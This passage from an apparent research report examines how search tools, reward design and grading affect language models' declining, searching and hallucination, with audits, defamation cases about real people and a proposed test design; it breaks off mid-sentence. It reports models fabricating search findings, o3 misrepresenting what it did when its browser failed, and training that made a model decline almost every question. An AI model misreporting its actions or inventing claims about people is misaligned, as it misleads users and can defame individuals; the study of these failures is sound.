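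Training can also produce behavior far from what the reward implies. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for declining. A reward of only 0.05 for declining favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 5%, but the model declined 99.9% of the questions. Searching in several steps is hard for an untrained model and declining is easy, so it probably settled on declining before it had learned to search.

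To prevent this, the researchers first trained the model on 5,000 examples of successful searching. They then based the reward for declining each question on how often the model had previously answered it correctly, with a larger reward when it had done so less often.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for declining | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
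| Reward adjusted to each question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The fixed and adjusted rewards led to almost the same error rate, but the adjusted one kept four more right answers out of every 100. Simply adding examples of declining to the supervised training data was much less effective. The model declined 11–13% of the questions whether such examples made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.

Part of the difficulty comes from how GRPO scales rewards. After it subtracts the group's average reward, it usually divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) proved in *EchoSpec* that this division can cancel out the size of the penalty. If two of eight replies decline and the other six are wrong, the declining replies score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 points or 10. With a penalty of 0.1, a model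 should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 9%, but in their experiments it declined 61–79% of questions that had an answer. Removing the division let them control how often the model declined.

How answers are graded in training also affects how often a model declines. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model gave almost no right answers and declined about 96% of the questions. A strict rule can mark a right answer wrong because of its wording, which makes answering seem riskier than it is. A newer assistant's caution may therefore be partly an unintended result of its training.

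### Searching too much, too little or at the wrong time

A model with a search tool can search as well as answer or decline, and its developer has to teach it when to search. Meta began with invented requests that needed a tool, such as questions about events after the model's training data ended. Human annotators then chose between possible next steps in a conversation. Meta also added easy questions that were answered directly even though the tools were available, so that the model would learn not to search for everything. A question about an obscure person falls between these two kinds of example, because it doesn't concern recent events and nothing in its wording shows that the answer is hard to recall.

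Search-R1, an open model from 2025 based on Qwen2.5-7B, learned by reinforcement instead, earning a reward only when its final answer matched the right one. This reward doesn't discourage unnecessary searches, and *SAAS* (2026) reports that such training leads models to search too much. *AdaSearch* (2025) found that penalising each search can lead models to search too little, and warns that counting searches can't distinguish useful ones from redundant ones.

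*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) describes a better method, which gives credit to each search separately. A second component, the critic, estimates the chance of a right final answer before and after every step. A search earns credit if it raises that estimate and almost none if it leaves it unchanged. The researchers counted a question as answerable from memory if the untrained model got it right at least once in five attempts without tools. They compared their method with two versions of Search-R1 that they trained themselves.

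| | Kumar and colleagues' method | Search-R1 (PPO) | Search-R1 (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched when memory failed | 97.8% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| Searched when memory could answer | 38.6% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy when memory could answer | 87.0% | 77.2% | 75.1% |

Treating searching like declining in the signal detection formulas gives a d′ of about 0.7 for the better Search-R1 version and 2.3 for the new method. The new model searched much less without missing more of the questions that needed a search. It was also more accurate on the questions it could have answered from memory, so some of the skipped searches would probably have led to wrong answers. But searching makes sense for a model that is right once in five attempts, so not all of the searches in the second row were wasteful.

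The critic separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.93 before any search took place. Much of that score could reflect differences between the study's five question sets rather than the model's sense of what it knew. The untrained model failed on 3% of the questions in one set and 93% in another. If the researchers mixed all five equally, a critic that recognised only which set a question came from would have scored about 0.87. Predicting which of two local politicians a model knows more about is likely to be much harder.

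Other tests also found that models often search, or use other tools, at the wrong time. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) checked whether each model needed a tool for a question and whether it used one. Depending on the model, need and use did not match in 31–42% of cases on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and in 27–54% on arithmetic. Models sometimes used tools they didn't need and sometimes failed to use tools they did need, so making them all search more would not fix the problem. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses invented names for its hardest factual questions, so, as in tests of declining, a model could do well on these by treating every unfamiliar name the same way.

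A model can also stop searching too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites another test, SeekBench, in which agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of cases. But searching for longer means processing more text. In Xie and colleagues' test, the number of tokens (words or word fragments) a model processed per right answer grew from 722 to more than 9,000 as it searched more.

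Stopping a search early is especially risky when several websites repeat the same mistake. Yang and colleagues took questions that models had answered correctly and added eight reworded copies of a false claim to the searchable pages. The page with the true answer was still there, but the models switched to the false answer on 58–73% of the questions. Search-R1's average number of searches fell from 2.49 to 1.89 because it stopped once a page stated an answer. When the models found the original page, they gave the false answer only 25–34% of the time. Training on such cases, with rewards for finding the original page, lowered the switching rate to 29–31%. Details about an obscure person could easily follow the same pattern, with one old error copied across several directory sites and the correct date on a single staff page.

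### Does learning to search change how a model answers without it?

A model that learns to search when it is unsure has to respond in some way to its own uncertainty. If the same signal also made it decline when search was unavailable, search training would be partly responsible for better closed-book results, but a tester who turned search off would attribute the improvement entirely to selectivity or caution. Search training could also have the opposite effect, because a model that could always look things up may never have been trained to decline.

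No published study appears to have trained copies of one model with and without search and then compared how well they decline to answer when they cannot search. Kumar and colleagues tested their trained models without tools, but to check whether the models had kept their general abilities, not whether they declined.

The closest evidence suggests that training a model to search can make it decline less often if only right answers earn a reward. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted. Within 100 training steps, the share it declined fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%. They cite an earlier study by Song and co-authors, which found that reinforcement fine-tuning lowers refusal rates on unanswerable questions.

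Every model that Yang and colleagues tested declined only 5–10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. Most of the original 47% was therefore general caution, and we can infer little from its loss about how well the model judged its knowledge. The reward is also more likely than the searching to have caused the drop, because in Wei and colleagues' experiment, the model that lost a point for declining stopped declining even when it had no retrieved documents.

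Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested a situation closer to a missing search tool. They removed the relevant Wikipedia articles from a search index and asked 557 questions that depended on them. In one condition, the search returned irrelevant passages, as real search engines often do. In another, it returned a message that it had found no reliable results. The table averages results from two question sets. Some attempts ended with no answer, so the last three columns may not add up to 100%.

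| | Declined, given irrelevant passages | Declined, told nothing was found | Wrong or hedged, told nothing was found | Right from memory, told nothing was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 26% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 40% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 47% | 45% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 94% | 5% |

Search-R1 almost never declined. In 72% of its wrong answers after such messages, its reasoning described a finding it had never been shown. This suggests that search training makes models worse at declining, but the researchers did not test Qwen2.5-7B, the model Search-R1 was built from. Qwen3-8B is from a later generation and may differ from Search-R1 in many other ways.

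The two newest Claude models also rarely declined, but this was because they fell back on memory when search failed. They were often right, and the grading overstates their errors because it used exact text matches and counted hedged answers as wrong. Answering from memory is sensible if the model knows the answer. For an obscure person, though, memory would seldom supply it, and the same habit would produce mostly errors.

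When the search returned irrelevant passages, a system instruction to reply "unknown" if there was no supporting evidence made Opus 5.5 decline 21% of the questions. Most of the answers lost this way were correct: right answers from memory fell by 16 percentage points, and wrong or hedged ones by only 4. The model was following its instruction, since a correct memory is not supporting evidence.

Another approach is to train models that memorise few facts. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text with most names of people, places and organisations replaced by placeholders. The models could recall almost no facts about named things. When given search results, a version with 1.7 billion parameters declined to answer 19% of one set of questions, compared with 11% for an ordinary model with the same design, and its accuracy was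 9 points higher. So a model with less to recall can make better use of what it reads, including noticing when the answer is missing. But such a model would be of little use without search, so the experiment doesn't show how search training affects how often a model declines when it can't search.

Training on one kind of task can change behavior on another. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with no tools involved, made models more likely to hallucinate about tools. Training a model to search could therefore plausibly change how often it declines to answer, but whether it declines more or less probably depends on whether the training rewards an honest "I don't know" after a failed search. OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting failure when its browser was broken, which may have encouraged it to decline in other situations too.

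OpenAI states in the GPT-5 system card that it trained its models to "browse effectively for up-to-date information" and focused on "reducing hallucinations when the models are relying on their own internal knowledge". The work on internal knowledge could explain the fall in GPT-5's closed-book errors without any effect from search training. Because the same models had both kinds of training, their published results can't show whether learning to search added to the improvement or reduced it.

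## Deployed assistants: usage data, audits and individual cases

The GPT-5 models had learned both to browse and to admit failure, and most people used them in ChatGPT. OpenAI's comparison on typical ChatGPT prompts, with browsing on, gives an idea of their error rate there. The first three rows below come from an OpenAI chart. The last row follows from the two above it if every claim is either correct or incorrect.

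| | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Claims with any error | 12.9% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Correct claims per response | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| Wrong claims per response (implied) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The new models, gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, each made about 1.3 fewer claims per response than the models they replaced, GPT-4o and o3. Some of the dropped claims were correct, so part of the improvement came from writing less. If GPT-4o had dropped that many claims at random, its wrong claims would have fallen from 1.01 to 0.84 per response, but gpt-5-main made only 0.63. The same cut would have lowered o3's wrong claims from 1.12 to 0.96, but gpt-5-thinking made only 0.34. Shorter answers could therefore explain about two fifths of gpt-5-main's improvement and one fifth of gpt-5-thinking's.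 Better searching, more knowledge or a better choice of what to leave out could explain the rest.

Most of gpt-5-thinking's remaining errors must have been minor, because it made about one wrong claim per three responses but only 4.8% of responses had a major error. If the errors were scattered randomly across responses, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. Whether the 4.8% is comparable with an outside audit's figure depends on which errors the audit counts.

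### How far to trust the automated grader

A language model with web access graded each response by extracting its factual claims and looking for major and minor errors. OpenAI also had people independently check some of these claims, and their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed.

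The 75% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the checked claims were false. In ordinary traffic about nine claims in ten are correct, so a grader that approved everything would agree with perfect human checkers about 90% of the time. The sample may have contained more errors than ordinary traffic does, but the absolute rates in the table are still less certain than their decimal places suggest.

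The comparison between models is probably more reliable, since the same grader marked all four. The true relative improvement is larger than measured if the grader wrongly flags a fixed share of correct claims, and smaller if the newer models' errors are harder to spot.

The grader has the same difficulty with obscure people as the assistant does. It can show that a famous composer's birthday is wrong by finding the right one, but it may find nothing about a dentist in Leeds, so an invented birthday for the dentist could easily pass.

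Questions about obscure people are also unlikely to affect an average over all ChatGPT traffic much. Suppose they make up 1% of conversations and 60% of the replies to them contain a major error. Removing all of those errors would lower an overall rate of 22.0% only to 21.4%. The fall from 22.0% to 4.8% would then have to come mostly from other subjects, and could have happened without any improvement for obscure people.

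### OpenAI's later figures do not form a series

OpenAI has since changed both the conversations and the models it compares.

| Model and date | Conversations tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Typical of ChatGPT | gpt-5-thinking had 78% fewer responses with a major error than o3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Users had flagged an error | 3% fewer responses with an error than GPT-5.4 |
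| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Users had flagged an error | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Three difficult sets | About 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Users had flagged an error | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |

The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol don't contradict each other, because they describe different models with the same name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company put a new version into ordinary ChatGPT chats in August, while people using ChatGPT Work or its coding product Codex kept the July version. The July version was compared with GPT-5.5, and the August version with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT.

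The August test used three sets of conversations: some that depended heavily on facts, some that users had flagged for errors, and some with difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual errors by roughly 60% on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial set, but by only about 30% on the other two. OpenAI warns that it chose these prompts to provoke errors, so the rates don't show how often ChatGPT users see errors.

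Multiplying these reductions together does not give the total improvement since 2025, because a 60% reduction on prompts chosen for difficulty may be much smaller on ordinary prompts.

OpenAI also sampled ordinary conversations for GPT-5.5 to look for deceptive behavior, as it had for GPT-5.2 Thinking. To estimate before release how a new model will behave, OpenAI takes recent conversations with the previous model, has the new one rewrite the last reply, and labels the result automatically.

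OpenAI removes identifying details from both the ordinary and the user-flagged conversations, which is a particular problem for questions about people. If the software removes the name from "Who is Jane Smith, the dentist in Leeds?", the question is no longer a useful test. Many of the questions where an assistant is most likely to invent a biography may therefore be missing from OpenAI's 2026 figures, or included only in garbled form.

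### The same question every day for ten weeks

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from the 2026 chatbot benchmark run by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Full Fact's staff put 22 questions to several leading models every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency included whether the chatbot expressed uncertainty and admitted its limits.

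Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the false claims behind the more sensitive civic questions, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The models sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between its four nations. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

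Asking each question daily for ten weeks gives about 70 answers per question from each model. This measures how much answers vary much better than a single reply would, but 22 questions are too few to estimate an error rate across everything people ask. None of the subjects Full Fact describes resembles a private individual's life story.

Day-to-day changes in a model's answers are also harder to explain in a product than in a laboratory. The answers may differ because the model picks its words partly at random, which would suggest that it was unsure. They may also differ because the search engine returned a different page or the company updated the product. Asking a model the same question several times is a reasonable way to detect guessing only if everything else stays fixed.

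In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in the first five months. Most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real. Some chatbots gave correct answers a few days later, often citing Full Fact's articles.

Those corrections evidently came from the web, not from an improvement in the model. Somebody had to research the claim and publish the result first. Fact-checkers do that for viral pictures, but almost never for claims about a little-known person's career.

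### When chatbots stopped declining

NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sources, has the longest-running audit that counts declined answers separately. It tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news and records whether each one repeats the claim, refutes it or declines to answer (a "non-response"). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% in August 2025, while responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

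NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff". It says that chatbots gained live web search, stopped declining to answer, and began to draw on unreliable pages, some of which propagandists had planted. GPT-5-mini changed in the opposite direction on SimpleQA, declining to answer far more often than its predecessor. An assistant can therefore become less cautious as a product while the models behind such products become more cautious in closed-book tests.

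The doubling alone gives an incomplete account. The table adds June figures from NewsGuard (2025) and July figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The refutation rates for both Augusts and all the figures in the last column are derived from the other figures.

| | Repeated the claim | Did not respond | Refuted the claim | False share of responses that answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
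| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Between the two Augusts, the share of prompts the chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero. Refutations also rose, from 51% to 65%, while false responses rose by 17 percentage points. Whether the chatbots got worse depends on how much harm a repeated falsehood does. If each refutation earns one point and each false response loses one, the score per 100 prompts barely changes, from 33 to 30. If each false response loses three points, the score drops from −3 to −40.

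The July results complicate NewsGuard's explanation. The chatbots answered 95% of the prompts that month, and a smaller share of their answers was false than in August 2024. They presumably had much the same search tools the following month, so search can't easily explain why false answers rose from 20% to 35%.

The choice of claims can probably shift the overall rate. NewsGuard tested every chatbot on ten false claims in each edition, presenting each claim in three ways. A single claim that most of the chatbots repeat can raise the overall rate by nearly ten points. The rates for individual chatbots are even less reliable, because each rests on about 30 responses. Euronews (2025) reported August rates of 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini and 40% for ChatGPT, so Claude and Gemini differed by only two responses.

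Even a perfectly measured increase would have two possible causes. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that AI companies gave chatbots web access and made them answer more prompts during the same year. Separating the two effects would have required testing a chatbot that could search but still declined as readily as before, or one that answered everything from memory.

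Later results show no steady trend either. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) found that chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of responses. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with internet access 30 questions based on 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian false narratives. The chatbots refuted the narratives about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR counted muddled answers as failures, so its failure rate of about a quarter is not directly comparable to NewsGuard's 28%.

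These audits test what happens when the web contains a false story. A search for an obscure person usually finds no story at all, but the same problem arises when the only page about that person is wrong. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

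### Declining for reasons other than ignorance

NewsGuard's "fail rate" counts non-responses as well as false answers, so a chatbot can have a high fail rate without inventing much. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed on 53% of prompts about pro-China false claims, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

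Those refusals are not evidence that the Chinese models judge their own knowledge better, but a table that listed only error rates might make the models look well calibrated. Western companies have also had rules about sensitive subjects. According to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, Gemini often declined to answer election questions before the UK general election of July 2024, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered them. If Gemini later answered more such questions, the reason could be a change in company policy rather than in the model.

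A rule against discussing private people would likewise reduce inventions without any change in the model.

### What broadcasters found

AI assistants can misreport web pages even when they have access to them. The BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and had its journalists review their answers to questions about the news. Tech.co's *Half of AI Answers About News Contain ‘Significant Issues’* reports that 51% of the answers had significant problems, and 19% of those that cited BBC content contained factual errors, such as wrong dates or numbers.

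In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published a larger study with broadcasters from many countries. Journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The assistants had almost stopped declining questions, at least about news, and turned down only about 0.5% of them.

That may often be sensible, since a question about the news usually has an answer somewhere on the web, and an assistant that searches well has little reason to decline. The refusal rate alone can't show whether the assistants should have declined more of the questions, because it doesn't measure how many they could not answer properly from the pages they found.

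The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) describes a test of AI search tools in which only ChatGPT Search answered all 200 queries. It was completely right on 28% of them and completely wrong on 57%. Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37%. The results are well over a year old, but they show that a search tool alone did not make an assistant hold back when it had failed to find the answer.

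More recent error rates depend heavily on the subject. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions, and Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. OpenAI reported a much lower rate of 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking, but it counted only major errors on everyday prompts. If it had counted responses with any error, the rate might have been closer to 29%.

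### Arve Hjalmar Holmen: search as the repair

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison. The crime was invented, but the reply got some details right, including his home town. In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had breached the requirement in European law that personal data be accurate.

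By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about people, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. OpenAI cited search as an improvement. noyb replied, in effect, that search had only hidden the problem, because the false information might still be inside the model.

Both may be right, but the murder story may not have been stored "inside the model". The model may have learned a few true things about Holmen and then continued with the kind of story that often follows a name in Norwegian news reports. If so, deleting his name from the training text might not stop a later model from inventing something equally bad. To avoid that, the later model would have to learn to decline to answer.

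To find out whether a newer model would still invent a crime, a tester would have to ask it about Holmen many times with search switched off. Even this would no longer be a fair test, because newspapers in several countries covered the complaint and newer models were probably trained on that coverage. Holmen is no longer obscure, so a model that describes him correctly today may be drawing on those reports.

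Holmen's case shows how much a product can improve for a user without any evidence that the model is better calibrated about what it knows. If a search for someone's name returned no useful pages, ChatGPT's answer would still depend on how the model handles a failed search.

### Ashley MacIsaac: search as the cause

In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after Google's AI summary falsely described him as a sex offender. The summary had apparently attributed to him the criminal record of another man named MacIsaac. The First Nation later apologised to the fiddler.

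MacIsaac is well known and much accurate text about him exists, so a model with no search tool might have described him correctly from memory. Search seems to have introduced the error by returning true statements about someone else with the same name. Namesakes also cause problems for researchers designing tests, but these errors are harder to catch in a product, which has no list of correct answers to check against.

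The product needed to check that the man in the court reports was the musician, for example by comparing their ages, occupations and home towns. A product could reasonably require a much closer match before showing a claim that someone committed a serious crime.

We can't tell from two cases which happens more often. People complain when an assistant invents something damaging about them, but they rarely report it when the assistant describes them accurately or says it knows nothing about them.

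### Why a better product does not reveal a better model

When GPT-5 launched, a router in ChatGPT chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and whether the user asked for harder thinking. Mini versions took over once users reached their usage limits. OpenAI kept retraining the router on signals such as users switching models.

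Routing alone can change an error rate. Suppose the router sends 20% of conversations to gpt-5-thinking and the rest to gpt-5-main. With the rates of major error in OpenAI's chart, 10.2% of responses would have one. If the router later sends 60% to gpt-5-thinking, the figure falls to 7.5%, although neither model has changed. (Real conversations would not fit this sum exactly, because the router tends to give the reasoning model the harder ones.)

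Companies also give their assistants hidden instructions, which can make a model decline more or less often. They can change these instructions and the search engine without renaming the product. Users also change what they ask. If people learn that an assistant can look things up, they may start asking about neighbours and job applicants, and the error rate could rise even as the assistant improves.

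Companies may also fix the specific failures that an audit finds. After NPR told Microsoft which queries had failed, Bing stopped showing an AI summary for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. An auditor who repeated those queries would find fewer false answers, and could mistake Bing's missing summaries for a sign that the product had learned to decline.

Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the queries in that test, while Google showed them for all but three. The companies reveal little about how they decide when to show a summary. Not showing one is a way of declining to answer, but it may be unrelated to the language model's confidence.

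### Searches that users cannot see

Explaining why an assistant gave a particular answer starts with knowing whether it searched the web. Products often show links or a note that a search is in progress, but an assistant may have searched even if no links appear. Users seldom see which queries it ran or which pages it opened but didn't use.

The AI Downside's *Gemini Often Won't Search the Web* (2026) claims that Google's software determines for each question whether Gemini may use its search tool, without informing the user. Its evidence includes complaints on Google's help forum and a leaked set of hidden instructions with a line forbidding search queries for the current prompt. It also reports that Gemini searched when a user asked about the weather in English, but not when the same user then asked in Finnish.

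This account comes from an anonymous blog and Google has not confirmed it, so the details are unproven. The arrangement would make sense, though, since most questions need no search and each search takes time and money. If the account is right, a Gemini answer written without a web search does not show that the model misjudged its own knowledge, because the model may not have had the option to search.

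Citations do not prove that an answer came from the web. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. A small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the others lacked citations. At that rate, a short biography with nine facts would contain one such claim on average, and the reader could not tell whether it came from an uncited page, came from the model's memory or was made up.

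Asking the assistant whether it searched may not help, because o3 often misrepresented what it had done when its browsing tool failed. Newer models do this much less, but a user still has to rely on what the assistant says.

Readers can also miss caveats that appear late in an answer. When asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the false story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Its caveat that it could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end, according to NPR. A grader looking for any sign of uncertainty would find one, even though a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would believe the story.

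## How to measure the two effects separately

Companies often change their models, search engines and hidden instructions together, so testers can't tell from a product's record which change reduced its errors. They can change one thing at a time if they use the models through the developers' APIs. The test needs an older and a newer model from one company, people to ask about, and a way to turn web search on and off.

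### Four groups of names

Search and caution affect answers about famous and unknown people so differently that a single average would hide both effects. The tester should choose four groups of people and report the results for each group separately.

| Group | What a search can find | What the group mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known people | Plenty | Whether the model declines questions it could answer |
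| Obscure people with web pages | One or a few useful pages | How much search adds |
| Consenting people with almost no web pages | Little or nothing | What the model does when search fails |
| Invented names | At most, people with similar names | Whether the model describes somebody who doesn't exist |

The people in the third group have to supply the right answers, because nobody else can. Their consent matters because the test sends their names to AI companies and may produce false claims about them.

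All four groups should get the same questions, such as year of birth, employer and place of study, in the same words, because differences in wording can reveal the group. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, compared questions about the day's news, which needed a search, with general knowledge questions, which didn't. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", but only one of the 200 general knowledge questions did. On a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching when necessary, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83–0.85 on news questions with a cue and 0.57–0.58 on those without, so some of their apparent self-knowledge was a response to the wording.

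Invented names should look like the real obscure ones. Raters found Jung and Gonen's invented events and works as plausible as rare real ones but less specific. To invent people, a tester could combine first names and surnames from the same records as the real group, then add the same kinds of detail, such as a town and an occupation. The details also make it less likely that a real namesake fits the description.

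### Three search settings

Each model answers every question with no search tool, with a working one, and with one that returns nothing. The first and last conditions both leave the model without search results, but they are tested separately because having a tool can change a model's answers even if it never uses the tool.

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. With no tools, the models got 98.2% right. When the researchers added a related tool that the question didn't require, such as one for looking up astronomical data, accuracy fell to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Without a tool it correctly identified an anemometer, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather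 information. Two of the six models were almost unaffected. Web search is much broader than these tools and may reduce accuracy less, but a tester can't assume that it has no such effect.

The difference between a model's results with no search tool and with a working one combines the effect of having the tool with the effect of the search results. Comparing a working tool with one that returns nothing comes closer to isolating the effect of the search results, because the model has the tool in both cases.

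The tool's response to a failed search should be worded the same way every time. Chandradevan and colleagues tested several wordings on questions whose answers they had removed from the search index. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined about 49% of these questions when the tool returned an empty list, 57% when it returned a message that it had found nothing reliable, and 81% when the message also included a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown". An empty list is best here because it gives the model no advice about what to do next.

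The instructions must also be the same for both models. Pathirage and Srijomkwan meant to give five commercial models the same instructions, but later found in their code that GPT-5 mini had never received the shared instructions, which included a sentence discouraging unnecessary searches. Grok 4 Fast's instructions contained a stray sentence about invoice data. A tester should save the exact text sent to each model and compare the copies before looking at any results.

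### Records, repeats and grades

The tester should log every tool call, with its query and the pages it returned, because models differ widely in how often they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that, on the same 1,000 prompts, GPT searched for 14% and Claude for 83%. It also found that the share of ChatGPT prompts that led to a search had risen steadily over time. The tester can't tell from error rates alone whether a newer model searches more often than an older one, so the logs are needed to check.

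Each question should go to each model several times, always in a new conversation, because answers that vary are a sign of guessing. A model's temperature setting controls how random its word choices are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering it to make the answers more uniform, because that changes the behavior under study and can even make the average score less precise.

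A grader then sorts the replies into:

- right
- wrong
- right about somebody else
- declined for lack of knowledge
- refused on privacy grounds
- denied that the person exists
- asked for a search, or said one was necessary.

The tester needs to count privacy refusals separately, but the reason a model states for declining may not be the actual cause. The tester could repeat some questions about people in the consenting group, adding that the person has agreed to take part. If the model then answers many questions it had declined, privacy was probably part of the reason.

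### Why the model's own choice to search misleads

Comparing the answers that followed a search with those that didn't can make a useful search tool look harmful. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked GPT-5-mini 783 factual questions and let it search up to twice for each. It got 94% right when it didn't search, 86% after one search and 65% after two. Yet its accuracy across all the questions was 85% with search available and 52% without it.

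Models tend to search when questions are harder, so their answers can be less accurate after a search than without one, even when searching helps. Suppose a model can correctly answer 95% of 500 easy questions and 10% of 500 hard ones from memory. It searches only for the hard ones, which raises its accuracy on them to 65%. Its answers are right 65% of the time after a search and 95% of the time without one, although search has raised the total number of right answers from 525 to 800.

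The same bias can distort a comparison between model generations. If a newer model also searches the web when questions are easy, the answers it gives after searching will be right more often, even if it is no better at finding or reading pages.

Assigning tool access at random avoids the bias, because the questions asked with the tool and those asked without it are then equally hard on average. The tester compares all the answers given with the tool available, including those where the model didn't use it, with all the answers given without it. Since nothing carries over from one conversation to the next, the tester can also ask every question in every setting. The order should still be random, so that changes to the web or the search engine during the test affect all settings alike.

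Randomly assigning access to search also lets us estimate how much search helped on the questions where the model chose to use it. In the example, accuracy rose by 27.5 points overall and the model searched for half of the questions, so the gain on those was 27.5 / 0.5 = 55 points. This calculation assumes that an unused tool has no effect on the answer, but Paturi and colleagues showed that this assumption can be badly wrong.

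Forcing the model to search for every question gives a more direct estimate. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran each question without search, with compulsory search and with the model free to choose. One task was to describe people and things that users had mentioned in real chats. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 with compulsory search and 0.85 when free to choose, in which case it searched for 32% of the questions. Taking the better of the no-search and compulsory-search answers to each question would have scored 0.94, which suggests that search helped with some questions and hurt with others. Some of that gain is luck, however, because answers vary between runs and taking the better of two would raise the score even if search had no effect.

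### Splitting the change

To see how much of an improvement comes from the model's closed-book behavior and how much from search, the tester needs both models' results with and without search. This table shows invented counts for 1,000 questions about obscure people who have web pages.

| Invented counts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, no search | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Older model, search | 640 | 240 | 120 |
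| Newer model, no search | 220 | 300 | 480 |
| Newer model, search | 680 | 90 | 230 |

With search on, the newer model gives 150 fewer wrong answers than the older one. Without search, it gives 300 fewer. Search removes 360 wrong answers from the older model but only 210 from the newer one, a difference of 150. So

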